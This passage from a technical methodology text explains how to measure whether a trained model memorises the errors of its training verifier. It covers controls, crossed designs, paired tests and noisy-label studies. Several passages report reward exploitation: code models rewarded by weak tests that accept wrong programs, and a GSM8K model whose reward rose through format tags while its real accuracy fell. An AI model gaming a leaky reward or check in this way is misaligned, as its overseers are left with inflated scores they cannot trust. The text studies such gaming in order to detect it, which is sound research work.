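The first control is the untrained model. The tester marks its outputs on the training items with the same verifiers. In a simulation, the untrained model's gap should be near zero, with any difference due to chance or unequal error rates. This control also shows which of the mistakes the verifier accepts were already present before training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined 11 persistent kinds of wrong program that a set of weak tests accepted. For nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as among the trained models'. Without this comparison, a tester could easily have concluded that training had taught the models those mistakes.

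With real verifiers, subtracting the untrained model's gap is not enough, because the gap also changes with the model's accuracy. Suppose A accepts 20% of wrong outputs, B accepts 5%, and neither rejects correct ones. A model that is right 40% of the time has a gap of 9 points, because A is more lenient with the 60% that are wrong. If the model improves to 80% without memorising anything, its gap falls to 3 points, and subtracting the earlier gap gives −6. A second control, a model trained on clean marks for the same number of steps, gives a better baseline because it has also improved. Its accuracy should be similar to that of the model under test, or the difference in accuracy will still distort the result.

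The third control trains on errors at the same rate but redraws them whenever an item comes up again. In the code, this means adding the number of the visit to the hash key during training:

```
u(A, (item, answer, visit))
```

The tester uses the original, fixed version of A for scoring. The model trained on redrawn errors has no repeated errors to memorise, so its expected gap is zero. If a gap appears after training on fixed errors but not after training on redrawn ones, that is good evidence that the persistence of the errors caused it. If training makes only one pass through the items, the two conditions are the same, so the control adds no evidence.

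Within a group of attempts, the redrawn errors should also have the same structure as the fixed ones. Plesner and colleagues compare four structures, in which a flip affects one test result for one attempt, all test results for one attempt, one test's results for the whole group, or all test results for the whole group. At the same flip rate, all four give a response the same average reward, but their effects on training can differ, as they do between whole-group flips and separate flips. If a fixed error affects every attempt that gives a particular answer, the redrawn error should too. The key above ensures this because identical answers within one visit share a hash value.

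### Crossing models with verifiers

A single trained model can have a gap because A is more lenient than B. The crossed design deals with this by training K models on the same items, each with its own verifier, and marking every model's saved outputs with all K verifiers. This gives a K × K grid of scores, with the scores from each model's own training verifier on the diagonal.

Every verifier then serves once as the training verifier and K − 1 times as a held-out one. If verifier 1 scores every model four points higher than verifier 2 does, it raises the gap of the model trained on it and lowers the gap of the model trained on verifier 2 by the same amount. These effects cancel when the tester compares the diagonal's average with the average of the other cells. The design needs K training runs, and marking K² sets of outputs usually takes little compute by comparison.

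Research on games played by several agents uses a grid of the same form. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes *joint policy correlation* matrices, which test whether agents have overfitted to the partners they trained with. Each of D separate runs trains a pair of players. Player 1 from every run then plays 100 episodes with player 2 from every run. If D̄ is the average reward on the diagonal and Ō is the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

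(D̄ − Ō)/D̄.

In one small game, players lost 34.2% of their reward when paired with a partner from another run, although the training conditions were identical. Two other games showed no such loss, presumably because the players did not need to coordinate. This grid varies the partner, which learned alongside a player, whereas a verifier usually stays the same during training. Diagonal and off-diagonal cells are otherwise compared in the same way.

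Using the same run seed for all K models removes a source of difference between them, but the result may hold only for that seed, so it is safer to repeat the whole grid with other run seeds. Zhang used the same five run seeds with each of two test suites. For four of those seeds, the two Qwen runs began with identical outputs, which made the comparison less noisy.

### Replacing the second seed with a real verifier

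For labels, a second annotator can replace the second seed, working from the same instructions without seeing the first annotator's answers. For a reward model, the tester can split the preference data at random and train one reward model on each half, then use one to train the policy and the other as the held-out verifier. This is better than comparing a half-data model with one trained on all the data, which would probably make fewer errors.

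For code, the second verifier can be another test suite. Zhang used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with an average of 3.1 tests each, and MBPP+, which adds an average of 105.4 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang rewarded one set of runs for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. The two suites have no tests in common for 313 of the 378 problems. Both sets of runs used the same 250 training problems, seeds and amount of computation, so only the reward differed.

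These suites meet one requirement of a seed gap, since they are different verifiers for the same programs, but their error rates differ. A hundred tests will catch many mistakes that three tests miss. The larger suite also makes errors. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and found that only 47.57% were wrong. The others included correct programs that faulty tests rejected, and programs that failed on inputs outside the problem's specification.

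Drawing several separate three-test suites from the large pool and using one for training would give a closer match. Their error rates would be similar, although a program that fails only on a rare input would probably pass most of them. Reward models built from the same base model also tend to share errors, as annotators with the same habits do.

Before training, the tester should have someone check a sample of the untrained model's outputs and estimate both error rates for each verifier. If a verifier accepts outputs that score above a threshold, moving the threshold can bring the rates closer together. A single threshold generally cannot match both rates, so the clean-marks control is still necessary.

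### Changing the items as well as the verifier

If the held-out verifier, B, is introduced on a new test set, as is normal in machine-learning evaluation, the comparison mixes memorised errors with ordinary differences in accuracy. Suppose a model has memorised none of A's errors and is right on 98% of seen items and 85% of new ones. If labels are binary and each verifier is wrong on 20% of items, the model agrees with A on about 79% of the seen items and with B on 71% of the new ones. This eight-point difference comes entirely from the model's lower accuracy on new items.

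Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) used an early form of seeded reward error in simulated control tasks. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, they divided the possible states into three bins and multiplied the reward in randomly selected bins by a number between −1 and 1. The seed fixed these multipliers, but it also set the starting state. To measure a seed gap, an experimenter would need to keep the starting states and redraw only the multipliers. Zhang and colleagues instead evaluated the trained agents with the original reward, which measures how well the agents do the real task.

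The training rewards in the MBPP experiment are also not directly comparable, because the two groups of models were scored on different test suites. The runs rewarded by the original tests earned 8.37 points more than those rewarded by the extra tests. On new problems, with both groups scored on the extra tests, their scores differed by only 0.20 points. By the argument from the four cells, this does not rule out memorised errors on the training problems. To rule them out, the tester needs results from both suites on the training outputs, which Zhang also recorded for the runs rewarded by the original tests.

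Those verdicts have to cover all the outputs. About 82% of the outputs that passed the original tests also passed the extra ones, but Zhang warns that this figure makes the model look better than it is. Only 49.97% of all outputs passed both suites. The reward's errors affect which outputs pass the original tests, so dropping the ones that fail changes the sample. It also removes programs that fail the original tests but pass the extra ones, and these count against A in the seed gap.

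### Choosing a checkpoint with the held-out verifier

A held-out verifier, B, is no longer held out if the tester uses it to decide when to stop training. The checkpoint that scores highest under B may match more of B's errors by chance, or it may come from before the model began to memorise the errors of the training verifier, A. Either makes the gap between the A and B scores look smaller.

The size of the first effect depends on the number of checkpoints. With 1,000 outputs and a true score of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points. If ten equally good checkpoints had independent scores, the best would exceed the average by about two points. Checkpoints from one run usually give many of the same answers, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it can still matter when the gap is a few points. Choosing by A's score has the opposite effect, since it favours checkpoints that agree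 with A's errors.

Fixing a checkpoint in advance avoids having to choose one later. Zhang used step 400 for the main comparison. Plesner and colleagues reported peak scores but warned that longer runs had more chances to reach a high peak, so they also averaged two evaluations at fixed steps, 239 and 259. Gupta and Joshi ask for both the final and the best checkpoint. If the tester has to select one, they can use a separate verifier that isn't used to calculate the gap.

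### Using the reward as the metric

Many training programs use the same function to reward the model and to report its accuracy, so a model that learns to exploit the function's errors seems to improve. In a small 2026 experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, using different functions to extract the answer. The strict function accepted only an answer inside the tags the prompt asked for, while another took the last number in the response.

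To compare these functions, the experimenter had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the final answer in 500 responses. The strict function rejected 96 of the 140 correct responses, and the last-number function rejected 12. Neither accepted more than five of the 360 wrong ones. Training with the strict function as the reward raised accuracy from 10.0% to 27.0% as measured by that function, but only from 26.5% to 28.2% as measured by the last-number function. The share of responses with the required tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%, so most of the apparent improvement was in the use of tags.

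In another run, the reward depended only on the tags and rose from 43.8% to 100%, while last-number accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. These errors follow the response's format, so new problems could reveal them. However, the difference between two extraction functions isn't a seed gap, because one makes far more errors than the other.

The experiment also shows why step 6 uses a single set of saved outputs. After training with the last-number reward, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5% when the reward function marked responses sampled at random from the model's probabilities. When Claude marked responses generated by always taking the most probable next token, the trained model got 16 of 50 problems right and the untrained model got 23. Both the marking and the way of generating responses changed, so we cannot tell which one reversed the result. With one run and 50 problems, the reversal could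 also be chance.

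## Reading the accuracy gap between seeds

After both verifiers mark the same saved outputs, the tester has two scores and must estimate how much memorisation the difference implies. No known paper derives this for the seed gap, so the formulas and worked examples below are original arithmetic based on textbook probability, except where a named study supplies the numbers.

### The formula for two possible answers

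Suppose that every item has two possible answers, as in spam detection. For each training item, let e be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let n be 1 if the training verifier A has the wrong label, and n′ be 1 if the held-out verifier B does. E[·] is the average over items. The model disagrees with A when exactly one of them is wrong, so

agreement with A = 1 − E[e] − E[n] + 2E[en],

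where E[en] is the share of items on which both are wrong. The formula for B has n′ in place of n. If both verifiers have the error rate ε, most of the terms cancel when we subtract:

gap = 2(E[en] − E[en′]).

B's errors had no part in training. If they are independent of the model's errors, E[en′] = εE[e], and the gap is twice a covariance:

gap = 2(E[en] − εE[e]) = 2 Cov(e, n).

The covariance is positive when the model is wrong more often on the items A mislabelled than on the rest, and zero when its mistakes are unrelated to A's.

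Now suppose the model is right everywhere except on a fraction m of A's errors, which it has memorised. E[e] and E[en] both equal mε, so

gap = 2mε(1 − ε).

The table gives the expected scores for an error rate of 0.2.

| Memorised fraction m | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | True accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
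| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

As m rises from 0 to 0.5, the score under A rises by ten points while true accuracy falls by ten. The gap between seeds reaches 0.16, more than the 0.10 loss of accuracy, because each memorised error usually adds a correct mark under A and removes one under B. In general, the accuracy loss is mε and the gap is 2(1 − ε)mε, which is nearly double the loss when errors are rare.

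A complete copy of A has a gap of 0.32 here, smaller than the 0.4 in the ten-item example, because independent verifiers share some errors and the verifiers in that example shared none.

How much memorisation a gap indicates depends on the verifier's error rate, ε. Under the formula, the largest possible gap is 2ε(1 − ε), which is 0.095 for a 5% error rate and 0.32 for a 20% one. A gap of 0.08 would mean that the model had memorised 84% of the errors in the first case and 25% in the second. To compare experiments, the tester should divide each gap by 2ε(1 − ε). Two independent verifiers disagree on the same share of items, 2ε(1 − ε), so the tester can estimate m by dividing the gap by their disagreement rate, without knowing any correct answers. If the verifiers share some errors, the estimate covers only the errors they do not share.

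### Ordinary mistakes and more than two answers

Real models make mistakes that have nothing to do with the verifier. Let w₁ be the model's error rate on the items that A mislabelled and w₀ its error rate on the others. Then

gap / 2ε(1 − ε) = w₁ − w₀.

How this difference relates to m depends on what the model memorised. If it recalls A's label for a share m of all items, right and wrong alike, and answers the rest with an error rate u, then w₁ = m + (1 − m)u and w₀ = (1 − m)u, so the difference is exactly m. If it memorised only the wrong labels and has the error rate u everywhere else, the difference is m(1 − u). With m = 0.5 and u = 0.1, the estimate would be 0.45 instead of 0.5, a discrepancy that is usually smaller than the sampling error.

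With C classes, assume that a verifier that errs picks each of the C − 1 wrong classes equally often. When the model repeats a wrong label from A, B gives the same wrong label with probability ε/(C − 1). The model's agreement with A is still 1 − ε + mε, and its agreement with B is

(1 − mε)(1 − ε) + mε · ε/(C − 1).

Subtracting gives

gap = mε(2 − εC/(C − 1)).

For ε = 0.2 and m = 0.5, the gap is 0.160 with two classes, 0.178 with ten, and 0.180 with a very large number. Under pair-flip noise, two verifiers that are both wrong about an item give it the same wrong label, so the two-class formula applies however many classes there are. A faulty answer key for mathematics problems behaves like noise with a very large number of classes. Errors that depend on the model's output as well as the item need a different calculation.

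### Agreement above 1 − ε

The score under A can be evidence of memorisation even before B marks anything. If the model has an error rate u and its errors are independent of A's, its expected agreement with A is

(1 − u)(1 − ε) + uε = 1 − ε − u(1 − 2ε).

For ε below one half, this agreement rate cannot exceed 1 − ε, and it reaches that limit only if the model makes no mistakes. If a model agrees with the verifier on 90% of the training items, and the verifier is wrong on 20% of those items, the model must therefore be repeating some of the verifier's errors.

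Baygorrea and Gomes recorded both quantities in their digit classifiers. With 20% of labels wrong, the network matched 79.0% of its training labels after five epochs and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong ones. After 200 epochs, it matched 99.2% of the labels and had memorised 97.9% of the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes did not score the network's answers on the training images against a second set of noisy labels, but their figures imply that it would have matched about 64% of those labels, giving a gap of about 0.35. Accuracy on new images fell 12 points, from a peak of 97.3% to 85.5%, which was less than the fall on the training images, where accuracy against the correct labels must have dropped to about 80%.

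This shortcut depends on an accurate value for ε. If the tester believes that A is wrong on 20% of items and the real rate is 15%, a perfect model will agree with A on 85% and appear to have memorised a quarter of A's errors. Agreement below 1 − ε doesn't rule out memorisation either. With ε = 0.2, a model that recalls A's label for 30% of items and gets a quarter of the rest wrong agrees with A on 75.5% of items, which is below the 80% expected of a perfect model. It agrees with B on 65.9%, and dividing the gap of 0.096 by 0.32 gives the correct m of 0.3.

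### A paired test

The gap depends only on the items that A and B label differently, because the model's answer scores the same under both verifiers when their labels agree. With two classes, the model's answer to each of these disputed items matches exactly one verifier's label. Let q be the share of disputed items on which it matches A's. If the model has memorised nothing, q should be near one half.

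If the model has memorised a fraction m of A's errors, it sides with A on all the disagreements where A is right and on a fraction m of those where A is wrong. The two kinds are equally common, so q = (1 + m)/2, or

m = 2q − 1.

With more classes, the two verifiers can give different wrong labels to the same item, and this formula slightly overestimates m. For ten classes, ε = 0.2 and a true m of 0.5, it gives 0.53 if the tester counts only the items on which the model matches exactly one verifier.

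The standard test for such data is McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies it to a similar comparison, between two methods of scoring one model on the same pairs of sentences. If b is the number of items on which the model matches only A and c the number on which it matches only B, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

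Two verifiers, A and B, that each have a 10% error rate will disagree on about 180 of 1,000 items. If the model agrees with A on 108 of those and with B on 72, then q = 0.6, m = 0.2 and the gap is 36/1,000, or 3.6 points. The test statistic is 35²/180 = 6.8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009. The 95% interval for m runs from about 0.06 to 0.34, so the model has probably memorised some of A's errors, but the estimate of how many is imprecise.

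If the model has memorised nothing, the standard error of m is 1/√180, or about 0.075. A memorised fraction of 0.1 would therefore often go unnoticed with 1,000 items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of items for comparing two models on the same prompts, and the formula also works for two verifiers marking one model:

N = (2.80 σ/δ)².

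Here δ is the difference to detect, σ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and 2.80 is the value for 80% power at the 5% level. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.1, δ is 0.018 and σ² is about 0.18, so the test needs about 4,400 training items. The table gives approximate numbers for other cases.

| Memorised fraction to detect | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,300 | 4,400 | 2,500 |
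| 0.2 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 610 |
| 0.5 | 330 | 170 | 100 |

In a simulation, the tester can make the test more sensitive by raising the verifiers' error rate, although the model may then memorise a different share of the errors. Kotawala also points out that it is easy to miscalculate the number of items needed. Several popular calculators assume two independent groups, and their users may adjust the result by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the groups. In Kotawala's example, this gives 515 items when the correct number is 1,028.

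A barely significant result comes from a test with about half the items it needed. Kotawala gives the example of two models that differ by 0.46 points on a 10,042-question benchmark, with p = 0.049 by one test and 0.054 by another. If a seed gap were this borderline, a repeat experiment would have roughly an even chance of missing a gap of the same size.

A tester can often get the standard error below 0.075. Part of that error arises because A and B may make different numbers of mistakes. If the tester has used the matching procedure to give them the same number, the standard error for a model that is wrong on 10% of items falls to about 0.045. McNemar's test then produces fewer false alarms than its nominal 5%, but it loses some sensitivity. Averaging over many held-out verifiers lowers the standard error further, towards 0.032.

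That is also the standard error from comparing w₁ with w₀ directly, which the tester can do whenever the correct answers are available. In a simulation, the tester already has those answers, and they measure memorisation more precisely than one held-out verifier does. The seed gap is most useful with real verifiers, when the tester can get a second set of marks but not a complete set of correct answers.

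### Unequal error rates

If the verifiers have different error rates, ε_A and ε_B, even a model that has memorised nothing has an expected gap of

(ε_B − ε_A)(1 − 2u),

where u is again the model's error rate. Suppose A is wrong on 8% of items, B is wrong on 12%, and the model is wrong on 10%. The gap is 0.032. The verifiers disagree on about 18% of items, so a tester who ignored the unequal rates would conclude that the model had memorised 18% of A's errors. Using more items makes this worse, since the false result becomes more significant.

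If the untrained model had an error rate of 30%, its gap would be 0.016, and subtracting it would remove only half of the bias. A tester who can estimate the error rate u of both models can correct for this by multiplying the untrained model's gap by the trained model's 1 − 2u divided by the untrained model's. Here the ratio is 0.8/0.4, which doubles 0.016 to the required 0.032. A classifier that starts from random parameters and guesses between two classes has u = 0.5, so its expected gap is always zero, and the tester has to use the model trained on clean marks as the baseline instead.

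The crossed design doesn't need an estimate of u. Suppose verifier 1 is wrong on 8% of items and verifier 2 on 12%. A separate model trains on each verifier, memorises a quarter of that verifier's errors and answers every other item correctly. The expected scores are as follows.

| | Marked by verifier 1 | Marked by verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on verifier 1 | 0.940 | 0.865 |
| Model trained on verifier 2 | 0.895 | 0.910 |

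Taken separately, the models have gaps of 0.075 and 0.015, which would give incorrect memorised fractions of 0.42 and 0.08. The mean of the diagonal is 0.925 and the mean of the other two cells is 0.880. Dividing their difference, 0.045, by the disagreement rate, 0.181, gives the correct fraction, 0.25.

Some bias remains if the models differ in accuracy as well. If one model had an ordinary error rate of 5% and the other 15%, the four-point difference between the verifiers would shift the result by 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.4 points. This shift matters only when the tester is looking for a very small gap.

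A grid also allows a test that makes few assumptions. If no model has memorised anything, it makes no difference which verifier each model trained on. The tester can compute the gap for every way of pairing the models with the verifiers and see where the real pairing ranks. Three models allow 6 pairings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Four models allow 24, which lowers it to 0.042. Testing at the 5% level therefore requires at least four training runs.

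### Variation from the items and the sampled answers

A significant paired test for one model shows that this model's answers follow this verifier's errors. It doesn't show how large the gap would be with other items, another draw of errors or another training run, which are separate sources of variation.

Kotawala notes that a test for a difference makes sense only if the prompts stand for a larger population, because the difference on exactly those prompts is a fixed number. The seed-gap test has a second source of chance, because even if the tester marks every training item, chance determined which of them A and B got wrong. The paired test allows for this, but it treats the items as independent. Five near-duplicate problems with the same wrong entry in their answer key provide less evidence than five unrelated errors.

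The usual correction multiplies the required number of items by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the size of the groups and r is the correlation within them. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 4,400 items become 13,200. Grouping can change conclusions. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and found it too small to separate four of the nine pairs. When Kotawala treated the questions from each of the 14 subjects as a group, the number of inseparable pairs rose to six.

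Several answers to one training item also form a group, since they share whatever error A makes on it. With eight answers to each of 1,000 problems, the tester should average the difference between A's and B's marks over the answers to each problem and then test the 1,000 averages, rather than treat the 8,000 answers as independent.

Benchmark scores can vary widely with the randomness in a model's answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, and the variation was worst on two competition sets of 30 and 40 problems. A model that is right 30% of the time has a standard error of 8 points on 30 problems, so much of this variation is ordinary small-sample noise. Verma (2026), in *What Broke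 & Why*, reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the sample grew to 500.

The seed gap is less sensitive to chance variation in the model's answers, because verifiers A and B mark the same saved answers and an unlucky set lowers both scores. If each verifier marked a separate set, the test would need about 2.5 times as many items for the same precision, assuming the model is right on 70% of items and each verifier errs on 10%. The advantage of sharing answers disappears for a model that is nearly always right, since its scores then vary only with the verifiers' errors.

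### Variation between training runs

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured how the run seed affects supervised fine-tuning. The results varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest, since that error accounts for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

In reinforcement learning for language models, average scores over several benchmarks often differ by no more than about a point between repeated runs. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three GRPO runs with averages of 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 on six mathematics benchmarks, although their scores on the 30-problem AIME 2024 set ranged from 24.2 to 26.5. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three runs per setting on programming problems had standard deviations below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter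 one.

The starting checkpoint matters too. *PRIOR* (2026) trained one vision-language model with the same GRPO settings from two different fine-tuned checkpoints. The standard deviation over three seeds was 0.19 points from one checkpoint and 1.08 from the other. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but this gap is a reason not to reuse an error margin from another experiment. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses three independent runs of its own recipe to estimate how far two runs must differ for the difference to be meaningful.

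*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) separates training variation from evaluation variation. Three nearly identical runs of a coding agent had average scores within 1.6 points of each other on one group of benchmarks and within 2.0 on another. The runs differed in the checkpoint exported and, in one case, the learning rate. A second evaluation of one checkpoint gave scores that differed from the first by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most individual benchmarks. Much of the difference between runs on a single small benchmark may therefore come from the evaluation.

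Other training set-ups are far less stable. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (Pant, Tonmoy and Fu, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. Four run seeds gave accuracies of 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7% and 7.7%. The mean is 26.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.6 percentage points, but no run came near the mean because two learned the task and two collapsed. With results like these, a tester should report the seed gap of every run, because the average doesn't describe either the working models or the collapsed ones.

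Run-to-run variation can also look like an effect of the reward. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak in a group conversation. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.536 before reinforcement learning, 0.520 after training with a reward for accuracy, and 0.549 with a reward that also encouraged the model to rely on its stated reasoning. They repeated training for one of the objectives with different seeds and found that these differences were within the variation between runs. A tester who trained only one model on fixed errors and one on redrawn errors could likewise attribute a chance difference in accuracy to the persistence of the errors.

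None of these studies measured the seed gap, so they don't show how much it varies from run to run. The gap probably varies less than accuracy does, because a worse run scores lower under both verifiers. But runs can also memorise the verifier's errors at different speeds, and comparing two verifiers on the same outputs does not cancel that difference.

### Changing the seeds together or separately

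The verifier seed also adds variation, since some sets of errors may be easier to memorise than others. Baygorrea and Gomes set the noise seed to the initialisation seed plus 10,000 in most of their runs, so the effects of the two seeds cannot be separated in those runs. They also trained nine networks at a noise rate of 40%, one for each combination of three noise seeds and three initialisation seeds. In these runs, the timing of a peak in one summary of the network's predicted probabilities seemed to depend more on the noise seed than on the initialisation seed. They treat this as a description of nine runs, not as a general finding.

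To estimate the average gap, the tester can change both seeds together, training several models, each with a new verifier seed and a new run seed, and computing an interval from their gaps. Suppose five runs have gaps of 4, 7, 5, 2 and 7 points. The mean is 5.0 and the standard deviation 2.1, so the 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 7.6 points. This interval includes variation from both seeds. Marking one model with 100 held-out verifiers would give a narrower interval, but it would describe only that model.

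A test of whether fixed errors cause a larger gap than redrawn ones should use the same run seeds in both conditions, because this can make the difference between them much less noisy. *The Illusion of Diversity* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with its own method on the same three seeds. The standard deviations of the scores were 0.46 and 0.60 points, so the difference between a run of each method with unrelated seeds would have a standard deviation of about 0.76. The differences between runs with the same seed were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Matching seeds won't always work this well, since two runs with the same seed can diverge once their rewards differ.

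### Patterns of results

The table combines the gap with the controls. "Near zero" means the interval includes zero and excludes any gap large enough to matter to the tester.

| Result | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Gap near zero, and agreement with A no higher than 1 − ε | The model has memorised few or none of the errors that A and B do not share | Whether the model had an opportunity to memorise them |
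| Gap not significant, but with a wide interval | Inconclusive | More training items, more held-out verifiers or more runs |
| Positive gap on seen items, none on new items | The model has memorised individual errors | A model trained on redrawn errors, which should have no gap |
| Similar positive gap on seen and new items | The model has learned a feature that A's errors follow, or B has a higher error rate | The crossed design |
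| Positive gap, with an equal gap for a model trained on clean marks | The verifiers have unequal error rates, or the original model already made some of A's mistakes | A hand-checked sample of both verifiers' marks |
| Gap near zero, but agreement with both verifiers above 1 − ε | A and B share errors that the model has learned, or their real error rate is lower than ε | Correct answers for a sample of items |
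| Clearly negative gap | A has a higher error rate than B | Both error rates on the saved outputs |
| Positive gap while true accuracy is still rising | The model is learning the task and memorising some errors at the same time | The gap and the true accuracy at later checkpoints fixed in advance |
| Large gap in some runs, none in others | Memorisation depends on the run seed or the verifier seed, or some runs collapsed | Results for each run, then a design that crosses the two seeds |

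## Classifiers trained on noisy labels

The best evidence that a model can memorise a fixed labeller's errors comes from image classifiers. Researchers corrupt some of the training labels, keep a record of the correct ones, and count how many wrong labels the trained network repeats. These experiments show when memorisation starts, how far it goes and how much it reduces accuracy. They rarely include a second faulty labeller, so readers usually have to work out the seed gap from the published figures.

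### Fitting labels that have no pattern

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the label of each of the 50,000 training images with a random one. They used the same settings as for the real labels. The table shows the accuracy (%) of networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

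| Network | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All four networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images, so high training accuracy is not evidence that a network has learned the task. If someone drew a second set of random labels for the same images, a network that had memorised the first set would match about 10% of the second, giving a seed gap of about 90 points. Zhang and colleagues didn't need a second set, because any agreement with random labels well above 10% has to come from memorisation.

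Zhang and colleagues say the networks could fit the random labels because the labels stayed the same in every epoch. They expected training to start slowly, since images of the same class now had unrelated labels. But after several passes through the data the networks fitted the labels quickly, and total training time rose by only a small constant factor.

The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random training labels but classified only 0.11% of new images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

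Networks of this size have enough capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n items with d input values each. For 50,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network has about 1.65 million. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training found them in the experiments.

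When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set at every noise level, but their error on new images rose steadily towards 90% as the noise increased. The networks learned whatever pattern remained in the labels and memorised the rest.

Standard regularisation, which restricts a network to reduce overfitting, did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. On ImageNet, a penalty on large weights lowered accuracy on the random training labels from 95.20% to 87.81%. With both the penalty and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, accuracy was 91.18%. But AlexNet could not fit the random CIFAR-10 labels at all with the weight penalty.

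In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) give regularisation a larger role. They trained networks on real and random CIFAR-10 labels, using several regularisation methods at many strengths, and found that some settings greatly slowed the fitting of random labels while barely affecting accuracy on the real task. Dropout worked best, especially combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images that the network gets wrong. The two papers are compatible, since a method can slow memorisation without preventing it in a long enough run. A random-label control should therefore use the same regularisation and training length as the real run.

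### Why networks learn the pattern first

Arpit and colleagues also examined the order in which networks learn. They trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits for one epoch from each of 100 random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. It got the same images right in nearly every run and the same others wrong, so some digits must fit the common patterns better than others. When they replaced the images with random noise, error rates differed between items no more than they would by chance.

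They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as the network fitted the rest. As accuracy fell, the share of images whose predicted class would flip after a tiny change to the pixels rose sharply. This suggests the network was drawing more complicated boundaries between classes to fit individual wrong labels.

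*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) explains why models learn correct labels before wrong ones by how strongly each item influences training. An item's influence is proportional to the difference between the model's probability for a class and the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are two classes, 30% of the labels are wrong, and the untrained model gives every item's true class a probability of 0.5. The difference is then 0.5 for every item, so all items have equal influence and the correctly labelled 70% outweigh the rest.

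If the model later gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on every item, each correctly labelled item has an influence of 0.1 and each mislabelled item has an influence of 0.9. The combined influence is 0.07 towards the truth and 0.27 away from it. The two influences balance at a probability of 0.7. From there, the model can fit the labels better only by using details that distinguish individual items, which leads it to memorise the wrong labels.

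Liu and colleagues prove that even a linear classifier goes through both stages, provided it has nearly as many features as training items and the classes vary little enough in each feature. With 30% wrong labels, the proof applies when the number of features is between 70% and 100% of the number of items. A simple model can therefore still memorise wrong labels unless it has few parameters relative to the data.

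### Three outcomes for a mislabelled image

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. For each mislabelled training image, they recorded whether the network predicted the true class, the wrong label or some third class. They call an image memorised when the network predicts its wrong label. With ordinary training, the network at first predicted the true class for many of these images, but later switched to the wrong labels.

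Accuracy against the correct labels does not show whether a classifier's wrong predictions are memorised labels or unrelated mistakes, which can be common for part of training. In Baygorrea and Gomes's digit classifiers, trained with 80% of labels wrong, unrelated mistakes made up 36% of the predictions on mislabelled images around epoch 16, but 3% by epoch 200.

Liu and colleagues used the early stage to prevent the later one. For each image i, they kept a running average tᵢ of the network's past predictions, and added a term to the usual loss:

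loss = cross-entropy + (λ/n) Σ log(1 − ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩).

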